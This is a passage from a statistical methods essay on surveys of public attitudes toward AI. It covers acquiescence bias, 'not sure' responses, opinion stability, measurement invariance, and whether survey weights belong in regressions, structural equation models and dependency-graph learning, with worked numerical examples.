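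The same survey limits how much blanket agreement can explain. Only 8.6% agreed that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up, so at most 8.6% can have agreed with every statement. Even if all of them did, another 12.6% agreed with both statements about unintended outcomes. But agreement bias may take a milder form that this limit doesn't cover, leading unsure people to choose "somewhat agree". In the survey, 27.9% chose that answer for the harmful outcomes and 30.5% for the valuable ones.

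Rating questions provide a check because they contain no statement to agree with. Of the same respondents, 85.6% called AI at least somewhat risky for society and 75% called it at least somewhat beneficial, so at least 60.6% saw both some risk and some benefit. This is good evidence of ambivalence, though the ambivalence may be mild. Nearly half chose the middle option for benefits, which people without a view may also choose. For risk, 48.6% chose one of the top two options, and for benefit 25.5% did, but these two groups need not overlap.

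The exact wording of the two statements is uncertain. The summary by Eom and colleagues uses "outcomes" in both, but their table of answers uses "consequences" in the one about harm. If respondents saw "consequences", which sounds more negative, the two statements were not exact opposites.

### One attitude or two

Researchers often combine several items into a scale. They use factor analysis to look for a small number of latent variables that could account for the correlations among the answers. A latent variable is an unmeasured trait, such as a general attitude to AI, that influences several answers.

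Rózsa, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, gave 704 Hungarians 12 positive items, such as "I am impressed by what AI can do", and eight negative ones. The positive and negative items formed two separate dimensions. The difference in wording can produce this split by itself, so the result does not establish that liking AI and fearing it are separate attitudes.

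Suppose that each person has a single attitude to AI and, unrelated to it, a tendency to agree:

answer to a positive item = attitude + tendency to agree + noise

answer to a negative item = −attitude + tendency to agree + noise

Suppose attitude accounts for 40% of the variance in the answers, the tendency to agree for 20% and noise for 40%. Two items worded in the same direction then correlate at 0.4 + 0.2, or 0.6, and two worded in opposite directions correlate at −0.4 + 0.2, or −0.2. Factor analysis produces a positive and a negative dimension that correlate at only −0.33 (−0.2 / 0.6), although the example includes only one attitude. If noise replaced the tendency to agree, the correlations would be 0.4 and −0.4, and one dimension would account for them all. The two-dimensional model fits the first set of correlations perfectly, so a good fit cannot rule out agreement bias. Agreement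 bias, like careless yes answers, can also add false edges to a dependency graph.

In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) argue that acceptance and fear are two ends of one spectrum. Their 12-item scale, which they first tested on 490 people, mixes positive and negative statements and gives a single score. Having equal numbers of each cancels out the tendency to agree, so a person who agrees with everything scores in the middle. But someone with both strong hopes and strong fears also scores in the middle, as does someone who doesn't care.

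The Hungarian data also give some support to the idea that positive and negative attitudes to AI are separate. People who were more sensitive to anxiety had more negative attitudes, while a clear sense of self did little to explain positive ones. If the two scores were opposite ends of one attitude, anything that predicted one should predict the other equally well in the opposite direction, unless it also affected how readily people agree with survey statements. The participants were students, four-fifths of them women, so the pattern may not hold for Hungarians in general.

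A better test is to state the same idea in both directions. Only agreement bias or inattention would make many people accept both "AI will improve medical care" and "AI will not improve medical care". In the Wisconsin survey's nearly opposite pair, 45.4% agreed that AI will make life better for the average person, and 34.9% agreed that it will make life worse. The published totals allow any overlap up to 34.9%, so they can't show whether many people agreed with both.

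### "Not sure" and the 622 missing people

The Wave 152 questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2025) gave online respondents no "not sure" option on the concern question, and about 1% left it blank. When Pew offered that option on a question about trusting AI with important decisions, 23% chose it. Some of the 38% who answered "equally concerned and excited" may therefore have had no particular feeling.

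Dropping "not sure" answers changes the result. In August 2024, 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, 5% expected more, 14% expected little difference and 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Excluding those who were not sure raises the share who expected fewer jobs to 77%. That figure covers only people who gave an opinion, so a headline that attributes it to "Americans" is wrong.

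The problem grows when an analysis uses several questions. Rafe and Das kept only the Wave 152 respondents with complete answers to all eight of their questions. This complete-case deletion removed 622 of 5,410 people, or 11.5%, and left 4,788. They can't have removed everyone who was unsure, because about twice that many people answered "not sure" to the trust question alone. Most of those answers must have stayed in the data, and a method for ordered answers has to give them a position in the order. Placing them between "yes" and "no" treats uncertainty as a moderate opinion.

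Few respondents skip a question, so blank answers are unlikely to account for all 622 people. Some probably answered "not sure" to an item where the analysts treated that answer as missing. In many surveys, women and people with less education choose "don't know" more often, so the remaining sample may over-represent confident, educated men.

Dropping the 622 people has a limited effect on a single percentage. If they differ by 10 points from the 4,788 who remain, the figure is off by about 1.2 points. Correlations between answers can change more. Suppose two answers correlate at 0.5 among the 4,788 and not at all among the 622, with the same averages and spread in both groups. The correlation for everyone is then 0.44, so dropping the 622 makes opinion look more coherent than it is. An analyst can check for this by comparing the 622 with the rest on age, education and the questions they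 did answer, and by repeating the analysis with "not sure" as its own category.

### Opinions made up on the spot

Many people without a settled view pick an answer anyway. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse analysed the answers of Americans who were asked the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electricity and housing to private business. People's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as they predicted their answers in 1958. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1960 answers should have been harder to predict. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views on the issue and the rest answered more or less at random.

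Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied in 1975 that the questions were at fault. He treated each answer as a lasting opinion plus measurement error, and once he corrected for the error, opinions looked very stable. The errors were also nearly as large among educated and politically interested people as among others, which suggested that they came from vague questions rather than from a lack of opinions.

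Answers in the two rounds of the Annenberg survey had a correlation of 0.64. This would happen if 64% of people gave exactly the same answer twice and the other 36% answered at random, or if everybody's opinion stayed the same and error made up 36% of the variance in the answers.

A third round would help to separate error from real change, though not Converse's explanation from Achen's. If error is equally large in each round and unrelated between rounds, the share of variance that reflects real opinion is:

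reliability = (correlation of rounds 1 and 2 × correlation of rounds 2 and 3) / correlation of rounds 1 and 3

If the correlations between all three pairs of rounds are 0.64, the reliability is 0.64 and opinions have not changed. If the correlation between the first and last rounds is 0.51 and the other two are still 0.64, the reliability is 0.80 and some people have really changed their minds.

Averaging answers to several questions on the same subject also reduces error. If four questions each have a reliability of 0.64 and their errors are unrelated, their average has a reliability of 0.88. This favours Achen's view in practice, because averaging purely random answers would not reveal a stable opinion. But averaging doesn't remove respondents' tendency to agree with statements unless the statements are worded in both directions.

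Many opinions about AI are probably weak. In 2024, 53% of US adults had heard only "a little" about it (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). Answers about remote possibilities seem especially easy to change. Alongside the forecasting tournament in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Either the examples or the new format could have caused the drop, since both were introduced together, but settled estimates would not have changed so much.

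### The same question for everyone

Comparisons between groups require measurement invariance: people with the same attitude must give the same answers on average, whatever their group or language and whenever they answer. For one item on a scale, the usual model is:

expected answer = intercept + loading × attitude

An item's loading is how much the expected answer changes with the attitude, and its intercept is the expected answer when the attitude is at zero. If one country's translation uses a milder word for "concerned", people there might score 0.4 points higher on the item than people with the same attitude in another country. The intercepts would then differ, and so would the national averages, even if attitudes in the two countries were the same.

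Researchers test for invariance in steps, checking first that the same items group together everywhere, then that the loadings match, then that the intercepts do. To test the loadings and intercepts, they force the values to be equal across groups and see how much worse the model fits. Equal loadings are enough to compare how attitudes relate to other things, such as age, but comparing averages requires equal intercepts too. For the Hungarian scale, Rózsa and colleagues had two people translate the items and a third, who didn't know the original, translate them back into English, which catches mistakes in wording. Finding two groups of items in Hungarian, as in the original, completes only the first step of testing for invariance.

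The test works when one item shifts differently from the others, but it fails when the meaning of "AI" changes for all of them at once. Suppose three items have loadings of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and people begin to picture a more powerful technology, which lowers their answers by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25 points. A fall of 0.5 in the attitude itself would produce the same pattern, so the items would pass the test and the analyst would wrongly report that people had turned against AI.

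*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two survey waves and suggests that the fall in acceptance may partly reflect changing ideas of what counts as AI. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) found that older Americans and those who knew more about AI tended to define it with words such as "artificial" and "fast", while younger and less knowledgeable people tended to use "smart" and "intelligent". *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) deliberately left several terms undefined because it treats people's changing interpretations as part of the opinion to be tracked. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how people react to the word "AI", but not if it is to measure how they judge a particular technology.

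Invariance tests of this kind need several items, and Pew's concern question is only one. Its wording has also changed. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". In 2026, Pew dropped the description of AI from its question about awareness, and the share who had heard "a lot" went from 47% to 48%. The new wording may have had no effect, or its effect may have hidden a real change in awareness. Giving the old version to a random half of the sample would have shown which.

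## Deciding whether weights belong in a regression or structural model

Statisticians agree that Pew should weight its 51%, but they have argued for decades about whether to weight the coefficients in a regression. Many studies of AI attitudes fit regressions, which estimate how one answer changes, on average, with another. A coefficient, or slope, might be the drop in support for regulation that goes with each extra point of trust in AI.

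Researchers disagree about whether to weight these models because a sample with the wrong mix of people can still give the right slope. If support for regulation falls with trust in AI at the same rate among young and old people, the age mix of the sample doesn't bias the slope. Weighting by age then corrects nothing and makes the estimate less precise. If the rates differ, the mix affects the estimate, but a single slope may then be a poor summary with or without weights.

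### Two groups, one slope

Suppose a population has two equal-sized groups, A and B, but 800 of a survey's 1,000 respondents belong to A. In group A, support for regulation falls by 0.4 points for each extra point of trust in AI, while in group B support is unrelated to trust. Trust has the same average in both groups and a standard deviation of 1. The scatter of support around each group's regression line also has a standard deviation of 1.

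To restore the balance, each member of A gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, and each member of B a weight of 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5. Because trust has the same average and spread in both groups, the slope for everyone is the average of the two groups' slopes. Without weights it is 0.8 × −0.4, or −0.32, and with weights it is 0.5 × −0.4, or −0.20. The standard errors in the table show how much each estimate would typically vary by chance.

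| Regression | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, unweighted | −0.32 | 0.03 |
| Everyone, weighted | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Group A | −0.40 | 0.04 |
| Group B | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The weighted slope is the right average for the population, but neither group has that slope. To estimate each group's slope, the analyst has to add an interaction term, which lets the slope differ between groups. Weighting also reduces precision. The design effect of these weights is 1.56, so the 1,000 respondents are equivalent to about 640 equally weighted ones.

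### The population's coefficient or the model's

The case for weighting starts with what the regression is meant to estimate. According to *Modelling Complex Survey Data Using R, SAS, SPSS and Stata* (2020), survey-weighted regression estimates the finite-population coefficient, which an analyst would get by running the same regression on every member of the population. In the example this is −0.20. That coefficient exists even if the true relationship is curved or differs between groups, so a weighted regression has a definite target even when the model is wrong. Statisticians call this approach design-based because it treats people's answers as fixed and attributes uncertainty to the random choice of whom to include.

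In a *Comment* (2007) on an article by the statistician Andrew Gelman, Danny Pfeffermann wrote that many analysts would weight even a model they believed to be correct, as protection against errors they hadn't noticed. A second *Comment* (2007) on the article argues that weights are practical because an analyst can use the ones in a data file without knowing in detail how the survey was done. Some pollsters also require weighting. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Weighted Sampling Inference*, Si, Pillai and Gelman (2013) quote the instructions for a 1988 CBS News/New York Times file, whose weight "must be used in any analysis".

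The argument against weighting is that if the regression is correct and selection depends only on its predictors, the unweighted coefficients are already unbiased and weights only add variance. If the slope had been −0.4 in both groups, both regressions would have been estimating −0.4, but weighting would have lost as much precision as dropping 360 respondents. In *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, Gelman (2007) therefore advises including as predictors all the variables that have an important effect on who responds and might also predict their answers. The analyst can then average the results over the known make-up of the population, which again gives −0.20 in the example with the interaction.

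Gelman also questions the design-based target, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to the whole population. He sees no clear reason to care about that slope when the relationship is curved. His objection is fair if the aim is to understand how attitudes work, but weaker if the aim is to describe a country in one number, as long as researchers report that number as an average.

The model-based approach is difficult to apply. Pew weights on at least eight traits. Eight traits with four categories each would make 65,536 combinations, far more than the 5,410 respondents in Wave 152. Gelman proposes multilevel models, which estimate small groups partly from the pattern in the rest of the data, but in 2007 he wrote that a practical solution had not yet been reached. Adding predictors can also change what a coefficient measures. Once party is in the regression, the coefficient on trust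 measures a difference between people of the same party, which may not be the comparison the analyst wanted.

Weighted estimates and unweighted regressions that control for the weighting variables can give quite different answers. Gelman compared them on a survey of New York City families in 1999 and 2001. The weighted share of adults in good or excellent health rose by 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.4. The regression estimate was 6.6 points, with a standard error of 1.4, so only the regression showed a clear improvement. For the share who felt safe in their neighbourhood, the two estimates were close, at 4.5 and 4.1 points.

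Nobody knows the true change in New York, so a simulation, where the true values are known, is a better test of weighting. In *Estimation of logistic regression parameters for complex survey data*, Iparragirre, Barrio and colleagues (2023) built two artificial populations from real surveys in the Basque Country and drew 500 samples from each. The first population consisted of companies, whose chance of selection ranged from 0.6% to 100% depending on their province, activity and size. The regression predicted whether a company had a website. In the population, the odds for one type of company were 3.9 times those for the reference type. The unweighted estimates of this ratio centred on 6.8 and the weighted ones on 3.5, although the weighted ones varied about twice as much on the log scale.

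With two more predictors in the regression, the true ratio became 2.3, and the estimates centred on 2.6 without weights and 2.3 with them. The weighted estimates were less biased but more variable, so the two methods now had about the same average squared error. In the second population, residents were sampled by region, and the outcome was whether a person was in the labour force. Region had little to do with that outcome, and both methods worked well.

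Iparragirre and colleagues recommend weighting, and their results support it as the safer default when selection rates vary widely and the analyst is unsure of the model. The results also support Gelman's advice, since two well-chosen predictors removed most of the bias. Pew's weights vary far less than those of the Basque companies, so whether to weight probably matters less in a regression on Wave 152.

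### Weighting the likelihood

To fit a model with weights, the analyst looks for the coefficients that make this sum as large as possible:

weighted log-likelihood = Σ wᵢ × log f(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

Here wᵢ is person i's weight, yᵢ is their answer, xᵢ is their predictors and θ is the coefficients. The function f gives the probability of the answer under the model, so its logarithm is close to zero when the model predicts the answer well and strongly negative when it predicts it badly. Suppose two people both want more regulation. The model gives the first, whose weight is 0.625, an 80% chance of that answer, and the second, whose weight is 2.5, a 30% chance. They contribute 0.625 × log 0.8, or −0.14, and 2.5 × log 0.3, or −3.01. The fit therefore improves far more if the coefficients change to make the second person's answer more probable than if they do the same for the first.

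Statisticians call this sum a pseudo-likelihood because it is not the log-probability of the data the survey collected. Das, Bandyopadhyay and Pati (2025) explain the difference in *Model-based inference in complex surveys through targeted resampling of weights*. A weight of 2.5 means that a respondent stands for other, similar people, but the formula treats those people as exact copies of the respondent, which would supply far more information than one interview does.

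The coefficients survive this fiction, but the usual standard errors do not. If the weights add up to 260 million adults, software that takes them literally will report almost no uncertainty. Rescaling them to add up to 1,000 helps, but in the example it still gives the weighted slope a standard error of 0.032, as if all 1,000 people counted equally. A sandwich estimator corrects this:

variance = A⁻¹ × B × A⁻¹

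A measures how sharply the weighted log-likelihood curves at its peak, and B measures how much people's weighted contributions vary. The weights are squared in B but not in A. For the slope in the example, A is 800 × 0.625 + 200 × 2.5, or 1,000, and B is about 800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5², or 1,562.5. The variance is B / A², and its square root, the standard error, is 0.040.

If a survey interviews several people in the same neighbourhood, the analyst must also add up their contributions to B before squaring, because neighbours' answers are often alike. Replicate weights also account for this similarity, without the algebra. The survey agency supplies many extra columns of weights, each dropping some neighbourhoods and raising the weights of the others. The analyst refits the model with every column and measures how much the coefficients vary.

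*Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation Under Complex Sampling* (Williams and Savitsky, 2019) reports an extreme simulation in which each cluster held five people with identical answers. The 90% intervals contained the true slope in only 56% of samples before a correction for the sampling design, and in 94% after it. In real data, *Hypotheses Testing from Complex Survey Data Using Bootstrap Weights* (2019) reports a regression on middle-school data in which the p-value for gender was 0.003 by the naive method and 0.022 with replicate weights, which would change the conclusion at the 1% significance level.

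Even a sandwich estimator can miss part of the uncertainty. Fienberg and Steorts (2014), in *Discussion of "Estimating the Distribution of Dietary Consumption Patterns"*, point out that survey weights include adjustments for non-response and population totals. These adjustments depend on who answered, so another sample would produce different weights. Fienberg and Steorts object in particular to Bayesian analyses that treat the weights as fixed, and argue that a fully Bayesian model would estimate them along with everything else. In one of Gelman's examples, a percentage had a true standard error of 2.2 points. Ignoring the weighting gave an estimate of 1.2 points, while a method that accounted for how the weights were made gave 2.1.

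A survey's published design effect is not enough to determine how much precision a regression coefficient loses. Williams and Savitsky used the 2014 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, with about 42,000 US adults, to predict whether people smoked from whether they had been seriously depressed in the past year. The design effect was 1.88 for the intercept and 1.12 for the slope. The sample was therefore as precise as a simple random sample of about 22,000 people for estimating how common smoking was among those who had not been depressed, and one of about 37,500 for estimating how much more common it was among those who had. Smoking rates vary between neighbourhoods, but a high local rate probably raises both groups' figures, so much of this variation cancels out when the groups are compared. In the simulation with identical answers, however, the design effect was slightly higher for the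 slope than for the intercept.

### Testing whether the weights matter

An analyst can begin by fitting the regression with and without weights, using suitable standard errors. If the model is right and selection depends only on its predictors, the two sets of coefficients should differ only by chance. In the example, they differ by 0.12. Under the same assumptions, the variance of the difference is the weighted variance minus the unweighted one, so its standard error is √(0.040² − 0.032²), or about 0.024. The difference is five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

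William DuMouchel and Greg Duncan published an equivalent test in 1983 that needs only an unweighted regression. The analyst adds the weight and its product with each other predictor, then tests whether the added coefficients are all zero. In the example, the slope on trust rises from −0.4 to 0 as the weight rises from 0.625 to 2.5, so the coefficient on weight × trust is 0.4 / 1.875, or 0.21. This coefficient is also about five times its standard error.

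Checking whether the weights correlate with the outcome is not enough, because they can appear unrelated to it until the predictors are held fixed. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Hurdle Beta-Binomial Model for Survey-Weighted Bounded Counts* (2026), a study of 6,785 childcare providers, makes this point and reports the correlation check alongside both kinds of regression test. The paper also corrects its first comparison of weighted and unweighted coefficients, which ignored the clustering of providers in the sample.

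When a test shows a difference between the weighted and unweighted estimates, the model is usually misspecified. The analyst should add the traits used in weighting, then their interactions with the main predictor, and test again. In the example, adding an interaction between group and trust removes the whole difference. If a difference remains, the relationship may be curved, or selection may be informative, meaning that taking part is related to the answers even among people with the same predictors. The weighted coefficient then describes the population better, provided that the weights capture why people took part.

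A test that finds no significant difference between the weighted and unweighted slopes is weaker evidence than one that finds a difference. With 100 respondents instead of 1,000, the same difference of 0.12 would have a standard error of 0.075, and most analysts would call it insignificant, although the bias would be just as large. The test also cannot detect selection that the weights do not reflect, so the two slopes can agree closely and both be wrong.

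For these reasons, it is better to publish both sets of coefficients than to use a test to choose one. In the example, a good report would give both −0.32 and −0.20 and explain that the gap comes from the difference between the groups' slopes, −0.40 and 0. A campaigner who saw only −0.20 might expect trust to matter a little to everyone.

### Structural equation models

A structural equation model fits several regressions together and can include latent variables. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) fits one to the answers of 3,524 US adults from May 2021. Its four latent variables, each measured by four questions, are individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and scepticism about technology. The model uses these and a set of background traits to predict whether people expect AI to benefit themselves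 and society. It then uses all of these, along with the expected benefits, to predict support for using AI, for managing it carefully and for government regulation. People who expected benefits were much more likely to support using AI, but this expectation was much more weakly related to their views on managing or regulating it.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues estimated the model by "weighted least squares", which is different from survey weighting. This method weights the correlations between questions by how precisely the data determine each one, and doesn't count any respondent more than another. The researchers mention no survey weights in their methods. Instead, the survey company filled quotas to match the census on age, gender, ethnicity and region, which does in advance what weighting on those four traits would do afterwards. The researchers caution that the sample may still differ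 from US adults in traits such as comfort with technology.

The model-based argument partly applies to this study, because the model includes age, gender, ethnicity, education, income and scepticism about technology. If only these traits affected who joined the sample, and the coefficients are the same for everyone, weights would add nothing. But the main model uses one set of coefficients for all respondents. If expected benefits matter more to people who are comfortable with technology, and the sample has too many of them, the model will overestimate how much expected benefits matter to the public.

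An analyst who has weights can fit a structural model to weighted correlations or use the weighted log-likelihood, and the standard errors need the same correction as before. More can go wrong than in a single regression, because the weights also affect how the latent variables are measured. For example, one of the questions on scepticism asks whether people feel uncomfortable about new technologies. If the answers correlate strongly with general scepticism among older people but only weakly among younger ones, weights that change the mix of ages also change the question's loading, and with it every coefficient that involves scepticism. The invariance tests used for comparing groups are therefore worth running before deciding whether to use weights.

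Indirect effects raise a further problem, which weighting does not solve. Take two groups of equal size, with invented numbers and all variables on the same scale in both:

| | Scepticism → expected benefit | Expected benefit → support for AI | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.40 |
| Group B | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Average of the groups | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.20 |

A model with only these two paths, fitted to both groups together with perfect weights, would recover the right coefficients, −0.5 and 0.25. But multiplying them gives an indirect effect of −0.125, when the average across the two groups is −0.20. A multigroup model avoids this error by estimating the paths separately for each group. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used one to compare six applications of AI, such as medical diagnosis and autonomous weapons, and the same technique works for groups that a survey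 has over- or under-represented.

To test whether weights matter in a structural equation model, the analyst can fit the model with and without weights for each set of replicate weights, then see how much the difference in each path coefficient varies across the sets. In a model with 50 paths, two or three differences will on average be significant at the 5% level by chance alone, so the analyst should decide beforehand which paths matter.

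### Weights and the choice of population

Even correct weights produce estimates only for the population they represent, and in international surveys the analyst has to choose that population. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, most of whom said whether AI is good or bad for humanity. For their models and cross-country averages, they rescaled the weights so that each country contributes the same total. Andorra, with about 80,000 inhabitants, therefore counts as much as Indonesia, with about 280 million. They state that the results describe the average of these 24 country samples and not the world's population.

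This choice affects the percentages. Under the survey's ordinary weights, which give more weight to countries with larger samples, 57.4% of people who gave an opinion were favourable. If each country counts equally, the averages that Flanders and Nungsari give for three groups of countries imply a figure of about 60%. Neither figure is an estimate for humanity, and both leave out the 17% of respondents who chose neither answer, most of whom had not heard of AI.

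People who think that science and technology make the world better tend to view AI favourably, but the strength of this link varies between groups of countries. In ten mostly richer countries, including Canada, Japan and the United States, the coefficient was 0.75 on the log-odds scale, so a typical step up in optimism went with a rise of 14 percentage points in the chance of a favourable answer. In ten others, including Kenya, Pakistan and Peru, the coefficient was 0.36, or 8 percentage points. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco it was −0.18, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

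The average of these coefficients is about 0.43 if every country counts equally. Weighting by population would lower it to roughly 0.32, because the last four countries make up a sixth of the list but have about 30% of its people. The first average suits a study of how countries differ, and the second suits a claim about the people who live in them. As in the example with two groups, the three separate coefficients are more informative than either average.

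No weighting can make the 24 countries represent the others. Flanders and Nungsari trained a prediction model on 23 countries at a time and tested it on the one left out. Given one favourable and one unfavourable respondent from that country, the model correctly identified the favourable one 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar model that had been trained on other people from the same countries was right 76% of the time.

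## Estimating a dependency graph from weighted survey data

In a regression, the analyst chooses the outcome and the predictors, whereas in structure learning an algorithm uses the data to choose the edges of a dependency graph. Poor weighting makes a regression coefficient somewhat too large or too small, but it can add or remove an edge in a graph, and most readers look only at which edges are present.

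### Scores and tests

*Learning Bayesian networks from demographic and health survey data* (2019) explains the two main ways algorithms pick edges. A score-based method scores graphs on how closely they fit the data, with a penalty for extra edges, and looks for the graph with the best score. Eight items allow about 784 billion DAGs, so the algorithm can't try them all. It usually starts with no edges, makes the single change that improves the score most, and repeats this until no change helps.

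A test-based method starts with an edge between every pair of items, then deletes some of them. The best-known example is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It deletes an edge if the two items show no significant association, either among all respondents or among those who gave the same answers to one or more other items.

The first section's example of 400 invented people illustrates both methods. Their concern about AI and their worry about too little regulation correlate at 0.36, so PC keeps the edge between those items after its first test. Each item correlates at 0.6 with the personal effect people expect from AI, which accounts for the whole correlation between them (0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0). Among people who expect the same effect, the association is therefore zero, and PC deletes the edge. A score-based method leaves it out for the same reason. Both methods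 keep the edges that connect each item to the expected effect.

PC tends to miss real edges. *Efficient Sampling and Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks* (2018) points out that the algorithm runs many tests, deletes an edge as soon as one shows no significant association, and never restores it. The graph can also depend on the order of the tests.

### The smallest correlation that earns an edge

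A common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For items on a roughly normal scale, each item contributes:

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + d × ln n

Here n is the sample size, RSS is the sum of squared errors in predicting the item from the items whose arrows point at it, and d is the number of coefficients used. A lower total is better. A new arrow multiplies RSS by 1 − r², where r is the partial correlation, the link that remains after accounting for the arrows already there. It also adds ln n to the penalty. The search therefore keeps the arrow if:

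−n × ln(1 − r²) > ln n

The smallest correlation that passes depends heavily on n:

| Number used as n | Source of the number | Smallest r kept |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000,000 | Weights that add up to all US adults | 0.0003 |
| 4,788 | Wave 152 respondents with complete answers | 0.042 |
| 3,325 | The same people, with a design effect of 1.44 | 0.049 |
| 1,801 | The largest of Rafe and Das's five groups | 0.064 |
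| 140 | The smallest of those groups | 0.19 |

If software treats weights that add up to 260 million as the sample size, the penalty for adding edges has almost no effect, and the search keeps an edge for any correlation above about 0.0003. Two unrelated items in a sample of 4,788 typically correlate at about 0.014 by chance, so the search would connect more than 98% of unrelated pairs.

Rescaling the weights to add up to 4,788 solves most of the problem. The rule then doesn't account for the extra noise from unequal weights, which raises the chance of a false edge between two unrelated items from about 0.4% to 1.5%. With 28 pairs of items, that is still less than one false edge on average.

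In a small group, the penalty can remove edges that would remain in a larger one. A partial correlation of 0.15 produces an edge in the group of 1,801 but not in the group of 140. Rafe and Das found eight edges in the largest group and three in the smallest, and described the smallest as consistent with "extreme or decoupled attitude positions". The penalty alone could produce much of that difference. One could check this by drawing random sets of 140 people from the largest group, learning a graph from each, and counting how many of the eight edges remain.

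Another option is to estimate the groups' graphs jointly, using data from each group to inform the estimates for the others. *Bayesian Inference of Multiple Ising Models for Heterogeneous Public Opinion Survey Networks* (Avalos-Pacheco, Lazzerini and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to confidence in ten institutions among 450 Americans, divided by hours spent online into groups of 147, 153 and 150. The model gives an edge in one group a higher probability if similar groups have it too, provided that the data support the similarity. This makes better use of small samples, but it can also hide a real difference between groups if only a few respondents provide evidence of it.

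### Where weights enter

Selection can create an edge that the population doesn't have. In the invented example, suppose people who are both more concerned than excited and worried about too little regulation are twice as likely as everyone else to take part. The sample grows to 536, and the partial correlation between concern and worry rises from 0 to 0.11. The left side of the BIC rule is now 6.7, which is greater than ln n (6.3), so the search adds a false edge. Giving those people half the weight of everyone else removes the edge, but weights based on age and education might not.

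A weight can enter the analysis in six places:

| Step | With weights | Risk without them |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the answer categories | Use the weighted share who chose each answer | The scores reflect the sample's mix of opinions |
| Correlations or counts | Count each person in proportion to their weight | Groups with too many respondents shape the edges |
| Sample size in the penalty | Use the effective sample size | Noise from unequal weights earns edges |
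| Independence tests | Adjust the tests for the survey design | Too many associations look significant |
| Resampling | Use replicate weights, or draw people by weight | The stability figures describe an unrepresentative sample |
| Holdout error | Weight each person's prediction error | A model that fits only over-represented groups looks good |

The correlations are the easiest to weight:

r = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

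Here x̄ and ȳ are weighted averages. Multiplying every weight by 50,000 leaves r unchanged, so an analyst who enters the sum of the weights as n can get a useless graph even when every correlation is correct.

### Survey versions of the score and the tests

Lumley and Scott (2015), in *AIC and BIC for Modeling with Complex Survey Data*, noted that thousands of published analyses of complex surveys quote BIC values, and that they knew of nothing in the literature to justify them. They derived a version for surveys. For a single coefficient, it amounts to keeping the coefficient if:

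(estimate / survey standard error)² > ln(effective sample size)

Suppose that two items in Wave 152 have a partial correlation of 0.045. Under the ordinary rule, the edge stays because 9.7 is greater than 8.5. Under the survey version, with a design effect of 1.44, the edge is dropped because 6.7 is less than 8.1. But design effects vary between coefficients. If this one's were 1.12, like the smoking coefficient's in the previous section, the edge would stay because 8.7 is greater than 8.4. The published margin of error therefore can't determine whether a borderline edge should stay.

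Lumley and Scott designed their criterion for choosing predictors within one regression. A DAG is a set of regressions, one for each item, so an analyst could apply the criterion to each in turn. However, unlike the ordinary BIC, the survey version may score a lone arrow between two items differently depending on its direction, because the survey standard error can depend on which item is the outcome. The search might then choose a direction because of the sampling design.

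Xu, Chen and Mantel's *Pseudo-likelihood-based Bayesian information criterion for variable selection in survey data* proposes a simpler criterion that uses the weighted likelihood but keeps the actual number of respondents in the penalty. Lumley and Scott expect the two criteria to choose similar models when design effects are close to one, and the criteria did so in an example where every design effect was below two. The simpler criterion keeps too many variables when design effects are larger, but it would probably be good enough for Wave 152.

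In the 1980s, the statisticians J. N. K. Rao and Alastair Scott adapted the chi-square test of independence to survey data by adjusting it for design effects. In the simplest case, a chi-square of 5.0 exceeds the usual 5% threshold of 3.84, but dividing it by a design effect of 1.44 gives 3.5, which doesn't. Lumley and Scott (2012) extended the approach to regression models in *Extensions of Rao-Scott tests*.

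In *Bayesian network structural learning from complex survey data*, Marella and Vicard (2022) build survey weights into the PC algorithm. For each pair of items, they calculate chi-square from the weighted shares. They then adjust the weights so that the two items become unrelated, build an artificial population from the adjusted sample, and draw 1,000 new samples from it. The chi-squares in those samples show how large a value chance alone would produce. If the chi-square from the original survey falls below their 95th percentile, the algorithm deletes the edge between the two items.

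Marella and Vicard tested this on simulated populations of 10,000, mostly with samples of 3,000. In a network of three items, the ordinary PC algorithm drew the wrong graph in 3% of simple random samples. When people with one answer were about 14 times as likely to be sampled as people with the other, it was wrong in 10.7% of samples. About two-thirds of those wrong graphs had an extra edge. Marella and Vicard's version of the algorithm was wrong in only 3.2% of these samples. In a network of ten items, it reduced the average number of wrong edges and directions from 9.3 to 3.4.

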